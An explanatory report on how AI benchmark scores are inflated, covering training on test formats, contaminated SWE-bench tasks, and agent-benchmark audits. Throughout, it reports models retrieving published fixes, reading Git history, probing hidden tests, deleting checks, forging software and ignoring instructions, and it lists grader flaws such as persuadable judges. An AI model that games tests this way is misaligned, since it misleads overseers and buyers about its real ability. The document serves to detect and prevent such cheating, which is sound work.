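A is the model's accuracy, C is its training computation, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and ε is noise. Models start to do better than random guessing when log C reaches c, and beyond that point accuracy rises with log C at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

Next, the team trained every model on the same practice material and tested the models again. For MMLU, the material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics examples from two public collections. The models went through the material three times.

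| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead before equal practice, in points | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Lead after equal practice (standard error) | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |
| Average change in a model's rank | 4.8 places | 7.7 places |
| Largest change in rank | 16 places | 21 places |

The older models gained far more from the practice, and the newer models' lead disappeared. (The second row comes from a slightly more flexible version of the regression, which the team used to estimate causes.) The GSM8K estimate is fairly imprecise. With a standard error of 3.2 points, newer models could still have a true lead of about 6 points, a third of the original. Even then, practice would explain most of the original lead.

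Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found support for this explanation when they trained copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the real newer models did, and the gap vanished once both groups had further practice. The team also found that equal practice cut the apparent progress since November 2023 to about a sixth, measuring progress as the improvement in the best accuracy available at each level of computation.

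### The same questions in another format

The team's most revealing experiment changed only the question format. In MMLU's usual format, the model sees a question with four lettered answers and must give the right letter. In the alternative, called a cloze test, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation.

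ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually use the cloze format. Newer models had no significant lead on either. When the team rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models took a large lead, similar to their lead on MMLU. When the team gave MMLU as a cloze test, that lead disappeared.

Memorised questions don't explain this pattern well, because both formats used the same questions. The newer models seem to have become better at answering with a letter, without knowing much more science or history. For MMLU, the evidence therefore favours the least flattering reading, that practice taught the models the format.

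GSM8K has no lettered options, so the equal result there is harder to interpret. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics examples may well learn some mathematics. If the older models caught up by learning to reason through word problems, the newer ones may have had a real skill that the older ones lacked. In that case, the equal result after equal training shows where the skill came from, and the original 19-point lead was real for anyone using the models as they were. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as misconduct. They compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers allowed everyone to do.

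Practice didn't remove the newer models' lead on every benchmark. The team tested the models on five harder benchmarks, reusing the practice material from MMLU and GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.2 points or less on MuSR, the reasoning test, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions whose publishers restrict access to limit leaks. It fell by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Both remaining leads were statistically significant.

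The team suspected that the practice questions were a poor match for MMLU Pro, since most had four options while MMLU Pro has ten. Cutting MMLU Pro to four options lowered the newer models' remaining lead from 2.4 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. This only weakly supports the team's explanation, because the change is small and fewer options also make the test easier. The newer models may simply have been somewhat better at hard questions.

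### Two models that swap places

Giving two models equal practice with a test's format can reverse their ranking even if it teaches them no new facts. Suppose model A has learned the answers to 60% of the questions in a four-option test, but its training included few questions with lettered options, so it picks the right letter for only half of these. Model B has learned the answers to 50% and is well practised with the format. Both guess whenever they can't use what they have learned, and are right a quarter of the time. A scores 47.5% and B scores 62.5%, but with as much practice as B, A would score 70%.

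| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from knowledge | 30% | 50% |
| Correct by guessing | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Score as released | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| Score after full practice | 70% | 62.5% |

Practice adds 22.5 points to A's score and nothing to B's, so A overtakes B. But too little practice could leave the weaker model, B, ahead. If A learned to use only 80% of its knowledge, it would score 61% and still trail B. It would need to use about 83% to match B's score. This is why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues insist on giving each model the same *and sufficient* practice.

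Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked whether such corrected rankings are more useful across different tests. They trained a separate copy of each of 61 models, of up to 14 billion parameters, for each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 of that benchmark's own training questions. They then tested the resulting 1,464 models on different questions from the same benchmarks.

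Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Before practice, τ averaged 0.52 across all pairs of benchmarks, so two benchmarks disagreed about roughly one pair of models in four. A buyer who chooses a model by its MMLU score may therefore pick a different one from a buyer who uses ARC Challenge (Zhang, 2026). After practice, the average was 0.76, or a disagreement on about one pair in eight. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and between the two mathematics tests it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

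The extra training seems to have uncovered a difference between the models that already existed, rather than making benchmarks agree more by making the models artificially alike. To check this, the team measured how well the base models predicted ordinary text from 2025 before the extra training. The ranking on this measure had an average τ of 0.78 with the rankings after the extra training. For models that had also received instruction training, the figure was only 0.51.

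Benchmarks can agree with each other without being accurate, though. After practice, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. The team thinks equal practice removed misleading differences in preparation, but it may also have removed some real specialisation. A developer that has invested in medical training data may have the best model for a clinic today, and giving every rival the same medical practice would hide that. The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look slightly better than it is, since the team excluded six for problems such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

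### What equal practice costs

Giving every model the same practice takes much more computing time than testing the models. In the 2024 study, training the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, compared with about 400 hours for all the tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could offset some of this extra time by using fewer benchmarks, because a ranking on one would predict the rankings on others.

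Evaluators also need suitable practice material, and many recent benchmarks don't come with any. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question to learn the format, then practises on the benchmark's other questions without seeing the answers. In this second stage, training rewards the model for each answer that matches the one it gives most often. Using a different starting question changed the result by less than a point.

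Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several models that other teams had built by training it further. In the published results, those models led the original by an average of 27 points. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared. However, as in the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, the training may have brought out memorised answers to MATH-500 as well as reasoning. When Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the scores were nearly the same, but the models could already have memorised both halves. The gaps among Llama models also shrank after practice, which is some evidence that memorisation isn't the whole explanation.

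One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead over the original Qwen even after equal practice. It had learned from the answers of a much stronger model. Training on mathematics can evidently do more than familiarise a model with a test, although most of the other training methods compared seem to have done little more than that.

These methods are of little use to outsiders who want to compare the leading commercial models. Training a model requires either its weights or a service that trains it on the customer's behalf, and some companies don't easily allow this. An evaluator who wanted to measure what the contractors' work did for Grok would also need to train rival models on the same private material, and exclusive contracts exist partly to prevent that. The experiments so far also cover fairly small models on short questions, so the results may not apply well to models that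 spend hours on a software project.

Whether a buyer should want equal practice, where it is possible, depends on what they will do with the model. Someone who will use the model as it comes should choose B in the example above, because A's extra knowledge is no help if it doesn't show in its answers. A company that plans to train the model on its own documents should choose A. A model that scores low at first may improve a lot with practice. Wang and Heckel also tested base models on a benchmark that requires diagnosing hospital patients from their histories, examinations and test results. The models did poorly at first, but after practice their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors.

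## SWE-bench: coding scores earned by finding the published fix

Many of the practice tasks that developers buy imitate SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. The bugs already have published fixes, so a model can also pass by remembering the fix or finding it during the test. OpenAI recommended two versions of the benchmark and abandoned both in less than two years.

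### From a repaired fault to a test question

Open-source projects publish their code, usually on GitHub. When a user reports a bug there, a programmer proposes a fix, often with new tests that fail without it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the programmer's task. It uses bugs that had already been fixed in 12 Python projects, with the code restored to its state just before each fix.

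The model sees the bug report and the old code, and must write a patch (a set of code changes). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of hidden tests that the patch must pass. One group checks that the bug is fixed, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

SWE-bench gives evaluators realistic tasks and automatic grading at little cost. But the original fix stays on GitHub and in every later version of the software, and it may even be on the test machine. Git, the tool programmers use to track changes to a project, stores each change as a "commit", and a copy of the project reset to its 2019 state can still contain commits from later years.

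### Strict tests and remembered fixes

To remove unfair tasks, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. It published the 500 best in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon quoted scores on it when they launched new models. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts.

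The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct patch didn't need. One task, for example, is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a model that gives its function a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior outside the task description. For example, one original fix corrected three faults in a mathematics function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one of them.

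The 59.4% is a share of the hard tasks only. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The audit could reveal little about tests that are too lenient, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a model tended to fail.

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. One task required adding an option called `edit_only` to the web framework Django, though the task description didn't clearly ask for it. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the option was introduced in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some of the passes may have been good guesses.

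OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, adapting its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the key line of a Django fix from a fragment of the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix from the task's ID number alone. GPT-5 could see the correct fix and might have given hints, so a second model checked the conversations for leaks and people reviewed the published examples. The results show that models from all three companies had seen some of the answers. Finding out how many would require statistical tests like those used for mathematics benchmarks.

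### Errors in opposite directions

An over-strict test fails a model that fixes the bug correctly but gives a new function a different name from the one in the published fix. A model that has memorized that fix reproduces the name and passes. Rejecting correct fixes lowers scores and memorization raises them, so an average score may look reasonable while comparisons between models are misleading.

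Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them have tests that nobody can pass without knowing the original patch. Model A can repair 80% of faults and has memorized none of the patches. Model B can repair 70% and has memorized 12 of the 20.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults it can repair | 80% | 70% |
| Passes on the 80 fair tasks | 64 | 56 |
| Passes on the 20 over-strict tasks | 0 | 12 |
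| Score | 64% | 68% |

The weaker model scores higher. Both scores understate the models' real ability, so someone looking for suspiciously high scores would see nothing wrong with either.

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It stopped reporting its own scores and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

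### The replacement

SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, has a public part with 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Many of the repairs span several files. OpenAI had questioned models and found less contamination there, and no model could recite a complete patch. The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months of the benchmark's release.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its advice. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and two separate reviews of the flagged tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The reviews agreed less well on what was wrong, and their judgments about the type of flaw overlapped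 in 74% of cases. The main problem was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass, in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI never published which tasks it had judged broken in either benchmark, so outsiders can't recalculate a model's score without those tasks. Ganhotra also notes that the developers knew about the risk of memorisation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation.

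Scale AI has since repaired the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) had 23 engineers check every task that two AI-assisted audits had flagged, which took 404 hours. They changed or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. Of those 480, 247 had faults in the grading scripts or the test machine, and another 21 fell under "miscellaneous". The remaining 212, or 29% of all tasks, had problems in the instructions or the tests themselves, which is close to OpenAI's 30%. The match is partly luck, because the two teams sorted flaws differently, but it makes OpenAI's figure more credible.

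The most common of these 212 flaws, found in 141 tasks, was a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions left out. In one task, the model had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to report "Sample.app", and no model passed. Dan and colleagues added a sentence about removing ".app", and all five systems they tried then solved the task.

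The startup Datacurve also checked SWE-Bench Pro's grading, using a language model as judge. According to VentureBeat, the tests rejected patches that the judge rated correct 24% of the time and accepted patches it rated wrong 8.5% of the time. These figures add up to the one-third of attempts that Datacurve says the tests misjudged, so both are probably shares of all attempts. If so, the tests made the average score about 15 points too low. But the judge can also be wrong, and a summary of a talk by Datacurve's James Shi (2026), in *DeepSWE*, notes that disagreement between the tests and a judge isn't the same as a true error rate.

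### Finding the fix during the test

A model that hasn't memorized a fix can still look it up if the test machine gives it access to the web or the project's history. In late 2025 this seemed rare. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its records of five models on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, run with internet access. It found two passes, both by o3, that came from reading a newer version of the code. That is about 0.1% of the runs, which NIST describes as a lower bound.

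In June 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer, published a study of how models passed SWE-Bench Pro. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how an AI auditor read the records of all 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max, without knowing which had passed. The auditor concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts.

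In 57% of all attempts, the model found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's Git history, because Cursor's copies of the test environment still contained later commits. Models sometimes inferred from the environment that a fix must exist. In a task from a related benchmark, the model could not reproduce a bug reported in 2019 because the test machine had a newer version of the program without the bug. The model inferred that someone had already fixed it and searched for the fix. Another model found a web page with a copy of the benchmark, including its hidden tests.

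### How much the scores depended on it

A buyer can't tell from the 63% how inflated the score was, since a model may look up an answer it could have worked out. To measure the inflation, Cursor reran the benchmark with the Git history removed and web access blocked except to approved package registries, the sites programmers use to install other people's software.

| Model on SWE-Bench Pro | Open | Closed | Drop in points |
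|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 |

In the open run, Opus 4.8 Max passed about 637 tasks, and by the auditor's count it had looked up the answer to about 401 of them. In the closed run it passed about 534, a net 103 fewer, so it seems to have been able to solve about three quarters of those 401 tasks without looking up the answers. While Scale AI was preparing its new version, an unnamed frontier model similarly copied the published repair in 351 of the tasks it solved. Dan and colleagues report that the model still passed 237 of these, or 68%, with GitHub blocked.

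This may also explain an apparent conflict over Opus 4.6. Datacurve found that the model had read the answer in the Git history in about 25% of its passes on SWE-Bench Pro, yet closing the environment lowered its score by less than a point in Cursor's test. Both can be true if the model mostly looked up repairs that it could have written. Datacurve's sample was also small, at roughly 90 attempts per model. The 25% is based on about a dozen cases, and with sampling error the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 39%. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, got a result closer to Cursor's. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with GitHub blocked and the history hidden, slightly higher than the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

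The closed score doesn't necessarily measure a model's true ability either. A copied patch, like a remembered one, passes an over-strict test because it contains the name or detail the test requires. Some of the 14 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost will have come from tasks that no honest solver could pass, and on those tasks the closed score is too low. Newer models do very well on the repaired benchmark without web access, and Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that Scale AI kept.

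### Rankings that change

Access to the answers can change a ranking, because some models gain about 20 points from it and others almost none. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models before and after hiding answer files, cutting the Git history and blocking sites that host code. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, fell from 78.80% to 57.32%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 49.98% to 49.11%. GLM-5.2's lead shrank from 29 points to 8. A model that scored 60% both times would have trailed GLM-5.2 by 19 points before the changes and led it by 3 after them.

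Jain's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark with more programming languages, contain real reversals of this kind. Cursor ran 18 combinations of model and effort setting, including these five.

| Model | Open | Closed | Rank when open | Rank when closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 3 | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 9 | 18 |
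| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 11 | 13 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 15 | 8 |

The strongest model kept its rank. In the middle of the ranking, Opus 4.6 moved from three points behind Composer 2.5 to more than four points ahead. A company that used the open scores to choose between those two for work on its own private code would have picked the wrong one. Many of the other models in the middle are within a point of each other, so chance may explain some of their changes in rank.

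Jain takes the results as evidence that newer and more sophisticated models look up answers far more often. The three generations of Opus that Cursor tested fit this pattern, but other evidence is mixed. GPT models had smaller gaps in Cursor's own runs. Datacurve caught Opus 4.6 reading the Git history more often than the newer Opus 4.7, and never caught GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 doing it. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for the still newer Opus 5, only 32 of its 642 attempts contacted a site that hosts code, although they had repaired the tasks and used a different setup. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, and attributed the differences largely to how developers train their models.

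Z.ai acknowledged in its technical report that GLM-5.2 had learned during reinforcement learning to read protected files and probe for hidden tests. The company added filters and an AI judge to suppress the habit, but the model still opened local answer files in 103 tasks on the original SWE-Bench Pro.

### The interests of the people measuring

Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested. It also has its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code, as the study recommends. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro of any model in the study, and Cursor says it doesn't consider the model's ordinary score there reliable. Cursor would probably have left that out if it were trying to flatter itself.

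Datacurve's criticism of SWE-Bench Pro is harder to judge because the company sells training data for coding models and published the criticism in May 2026 alongside its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Experienced programmers wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks specifically for the benchmark, so no published fixes existed when it came out. Scale AI also has a stake, since it provides evaluation services to the developers whose models it ranks, according to VentureBeat.

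Datacurve revised its scores within weeks. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) attributes the changes to a cleaner grading environment, more stable software versions and the removal of tests that passed or failed at random. GPT-5.5 went from 70% to 67% at its highest effort setting and from 48% to 54% at medium. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, but the order at the top stayed the same. That nine-point correction is larger than the drop that closing the web caused for most models in Cursor's Multilingual test, even though DeepSWE's designers had taken unusual care over grading. Datacurve also searched the projects behind its tasks for similar changes that a model could have copied, and found none as of 5 June. However, it has put the tasks and reference solutions on GitHub, where future models could find them.

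### Comparing open and closed runs

The most direct way to detect answer lookup is to run the same model with and without access to the answers. Scale AI did an early version of this on other benchmarks by blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks' answers. According to NIST, this cut performance by about 15%.

Comparing the runs task by task also shows how much of the change is chance. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, 186 of GLM-5.2's passes became failures in the closed run, and 15 of its failures became passes. Closing the web is unlikely to have helped the model, so those 15 are mostly ordinary variation between runs. About as many of the 186 probably changed for the same reason, which leaves roughly 170 that depended on access to the answers. That would be a drop of 23 points instead of the published 21.5, so the two figures may come from different sets of runs. Opus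 4.6's change of less than a point can't be distinguished from zero, because a single score of around 70% on 731 tasks has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

The two runs must differ only in web access. Most evaluators run models inside a scaffold, software that lets the model issue commands and read the results, and the scaffold can affect scores as much as web access does. When CAIS moved GPT-5.4-nano from a plain command line to OpenAI's scaffold, the model's score rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. Someone comparing one laboratory's closed score with another's open score could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of answer lookup.

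Evaluators also mean different things by "closed". Epoch AI, a research group that runs many public benchmarks, allows no network access for SWE-bench Verified (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

| Evaluator | Network access that remains | Git history |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Everything except GitHub | Hidden until grading |
| *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* | Everything except listed code-hosting sites | Replaced by a single commit |
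| Jain | Approved package registries | Removed until grading |
| Epoch AI | None | Nothing after the fault report |
| Dan and colleagues | The connection to the model | No commit containing the repair |

Models can also find the fix through an open package registry, because later releases of a project include it. CAISI saw o3 install the newest version of a library and read its code, and Poolside caught models searching package registries and web archives after it blocked GitHub. Cursor's closed scores may therefore still reflect some fixes that models looked up.

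Complete isolation may make a model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, because some tasks require downloading software. A few models that Dan and colleagues tested responded by forging the missing software, and their patches passed until the team graded each one on a fresh machine. Isolation also can't remove what a model remembers from training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the repairs in their benchmark are older than the models they tested, so even Opus 5's 99.4% may partly reflect memory.

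### Reading the transcripts

An evaluator who can't repeat an expensive test can instead audit the transcript, the record of what the model did. Transcripts are long, so another model usually reads them first, and it makes mistakes. Jain gives no error rate for Cursor's auditor.

How much the auditor's false positives matter depends on how common lookups are. Suppose the auditor caught every real lookup but wrongly flagged 20% of honest attempts. If t is the true share of lookups, the auditor would flag a share of t + 0.2 × (1 − t). Setting this equal to the 0.63 it flagged gives t = 0.54, so more than half of Opus 4.8 Max's passes would still have come from retrieved answers. The same auditor would have flagged about 100 of the 498 attempts by each model in CAISI's records, even if none of them had looked up anything. CAISI's count of two is believable because people checked every case.

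*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI improved its auditor. CAISI started with a version designed to flag too much, had people review the flagged cases, and used the auditor's mistakes to write clearer rules. Combining the verdicts of several models evened out their individual errors. Showing the auditor the intended solution also helped it distinguish unusual but legitimate answers from shortcuts. This procedure removes false alarms much better than it finds missed cases, so CAISI's figures are lower bounds.

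AI reviewers have also raised many false alarms about the tasks themselves. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks the audits had picked out. More than half of the rejected flags claimed that the instructions gave the solution away. Poolside's reviewers work well on known tricks, but a judge that relies on a list of them will miss new ones.

### A jump on one benchmark

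Poolside found its own problem without an audit or a second run. Over one weekend, a version of its Laguna M.1 model that was still in training gained 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro and reached about 64%, which put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't made the same jump, so Poolside suspected a trick and discovered that its agent had been searching the Git history.

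This check takes almost no extra work for a developer that already runs several benchmarks, and Poolside knew from the sudden rise which training run to examine. But it can fail when the comparison benchmarks have the same weakness. Poolside found the same kind of history leak in Multi-SWE-bench, and to a lesser extent in SWE-bench Multilingual, so a model that exploited the leak might have improved on those too. The comparison therefore has to include tests built in a different way. A jump on only one benchmark can also reflect real improvement, for instance if the developer has just added training data in a programming language that only that benchmark uses.

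### When searching is part of the job

Programmers routinely search the web, and a model that ignored a published solution would waste its employer's money. VentureBeat notes that some people might call Claude's behaviour resourceful. Poolside couldn't easily classify one case. A model had to recreate a program that renders realistic light, and it studied a well-known small program of the same kind on the author's website. That program was similar to the answer but not a copy of it, and adapting a solution to a similar problem is an important engineering skill.

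CAISI objects to models looking up the published fix on SWE-bench because each task recreates the situation before that fix existed, when the original programmer had no fix to copy. A high score from copying is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would fix a bug that nobody has fixed, which is the situation the benchmark is meant to represent. Reading documentation or the code of other software the project uses doesn't raise this problem, because the original programmer could have done so too.

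The defence is much stronger when the buyer's own bugs have public fixes. For example, a company may run an old version of an open-source database with a bug that the developers fixed two years ago. Finding that fix and adapting it to the old version is the right way to do the job, and an open test measures that skill better than a closed one. Jain accepts that broad access may be part of the task in some evaluations, as long as the evaluator decides this beforehand and reports it with the results.

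The rules also have to be clear to the model. Poolside added a sentence to its task instructions telling the model not to use online solutions or copy from other parts of the project's history. In early tests, the model did so less often but didn't stop. It had arguably been using the resources available to it before the change, but now it was disobeying an instruction, which few buyers would want even from a model that finds the right patch. Instructions can also make this behaviour more common. Cursor's models tried to look up answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

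A buyer can weight the open and closed scores by the share of its bugs that already have a published fix. Suppose that share is 10%, and that SWE-Bench Pro results carry over to the company's code. Composer 2.5 would then fix about 0.1 × 74.7 + 0.9 × 54.0 = 56% of the bugs, and Opus 4.8 Max about 74%. Both figures are within about two points of the closed scores. The open score would be the better guide only if more than half of the company's bugs had a published fix.

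## Agent benchmarks that award marks for work not done

On many agent benchmarks, a model could get full marks without doing any of the work. This goes further than copying the published fix for a SWE-bench bug, which still means submitting code that works. The tasks on agent benchmarks range from repairing programs to using websites and breaking into practice servers, and a program usually grades the results. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited ten of these benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task.

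### The Berkeley audits

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditor built on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. BenchJack first installs the benchmark and maps every point where the grader handles something the tested model could have changed. It then searches the code for known types of flaw and records how serious each one is. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, and keeps revising it to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks.

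To keep the exploits realistic, the team required each one to go through the benchmark's official entry point with an ordinary agent and to use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. Otherwise, the audit would only have shown that evaluators can falsify their own results.

The ten benchmarks contain 8,614 tasks. They include SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, WebArena (which tests models on websites) and OSWorld (which has them operate a desktop computer). BenchJack got less than 90% only on AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one trick to work on all. An earlier Berkeley audit had produced an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) says that agent made every test report a pass.

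BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change what the grader sees |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Running the agent's material | The grader executes something the agent wrote |
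| Persuadable judge | A language model grades the work and may follow instructions hidden in it |
| Weak matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the right words |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks something easier than the task, or never checks the answer |
| Unverified reports | The grader accepts results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

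A constant answer won on AlpacaEval because the judge was persuadable. CAISI found a shipped answer in its own tests, where its agents had discovered a solution that someone had left in a configuration file by mistake.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how easy it is to exploit, because most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. In a 500-task benchmark, thirty flaws that each affect one task can change a score by at most six points, but one flaw in the shared grading program can change it by 100. Most of the near-perfect scores came from shared environments and unverified reports, which an agent can exploit without looking at individual tasks.

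### Which benchmarks could be repaired

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the patched benchmarks, it usually found another exploit, and only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

Those four benchmarks were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. The team put them through up to three rounds of attack and repair, which reduced the exploitable share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after their first patch. If an agent and its grader run in the same process, for example, patching one exploit leaves the agent many other ways to interfere, so the evaluator has to redesign the benchmark to separate the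 agent from the grader.

Even the zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. A stronger attacker might find more. Because Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, a flaw it tends to overlook could survive every round. A patch can also make the grader reject correct work, a problem already seen in SWE-bench's over-strict tests, so an evaluator should rerun known correct solutions after each repair.

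### An agent that does nothing

A check that takes much less work is to run an agent that does nothing and see what it scores. Suppose a benchmark for airline customer service has 50 requests, and the right response to 20 of them is to refuse. If the grader only compares the booking database with its correct final state, an agent that never replies passes all 20 and scores 40%. The evaluator can fix this by also checking that the agent told the customer no.

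Any submission that should fail can be used to check a benchmark. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of coding tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass. To check the SWE-bench tasks, the team submitted the original fix and an empty patch to each. One of the two passed on 8.8% of the tasks altered in one way and 3.4% of those altered in another, and the team removed these tasks.

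But an idle agent only exposes graders that award marks for doing nothing. It would score close to zero on SWE-bench, because some of the hidden tests fail until the bug is fixed, yet BenchJack could pass nearly all of the tasks. Designers therefore also need to test a benchmark with an agent that tries hard to score without doing any of the work. Wang and colleagues recommend running such attacks before release, in a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers.

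### Exploitable and exploited

None of this proves that any published score on the ten benchmarks was false. BenchJack could study each benchmark's source code and was explicitly told to beat the benchmark. A model taking the test is usually trained to pass the task it is given, and may never look for the flaw. One published score was inflated, however. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' history.

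Measuring how often models exploit such flaws requires reading the records of real tests, as CAISI, the US government's evaluator, did with its own logs in 2025. Hamin and Edelman list the share of runs in which a model succeeded by cheating.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found published solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code | 0.1% |
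| SWE-bench Verified | Got past the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version | Disabled the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

SWE-bench is easy to exploit, but models rarely succeeded in exploiting it in CAISI's logs. BenchJack could pass almost every task without a fix. In the logs, only o4-mini did so, on 5 of 498 tasks, by removing existing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests. Several models also edited the test files, but this gained them nothing because the grader restores those files before running them. The grader doesn't restore everything, which is why BenchJack's exploit worked.

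The higher rate on CVE-Bench came from loopholes in particular tasks, which several models found independently. This suggests that a benchmark's design can affect the rate of cheating more than which model is tested. These figures are all lower bounds and count only successful cheating. On Cybench, where a model must find a secret string called a flag, each of the 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one of the 40 tasks, but CAISI never saw a guess succeed.

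### Twenty-two models on hacking puzzles

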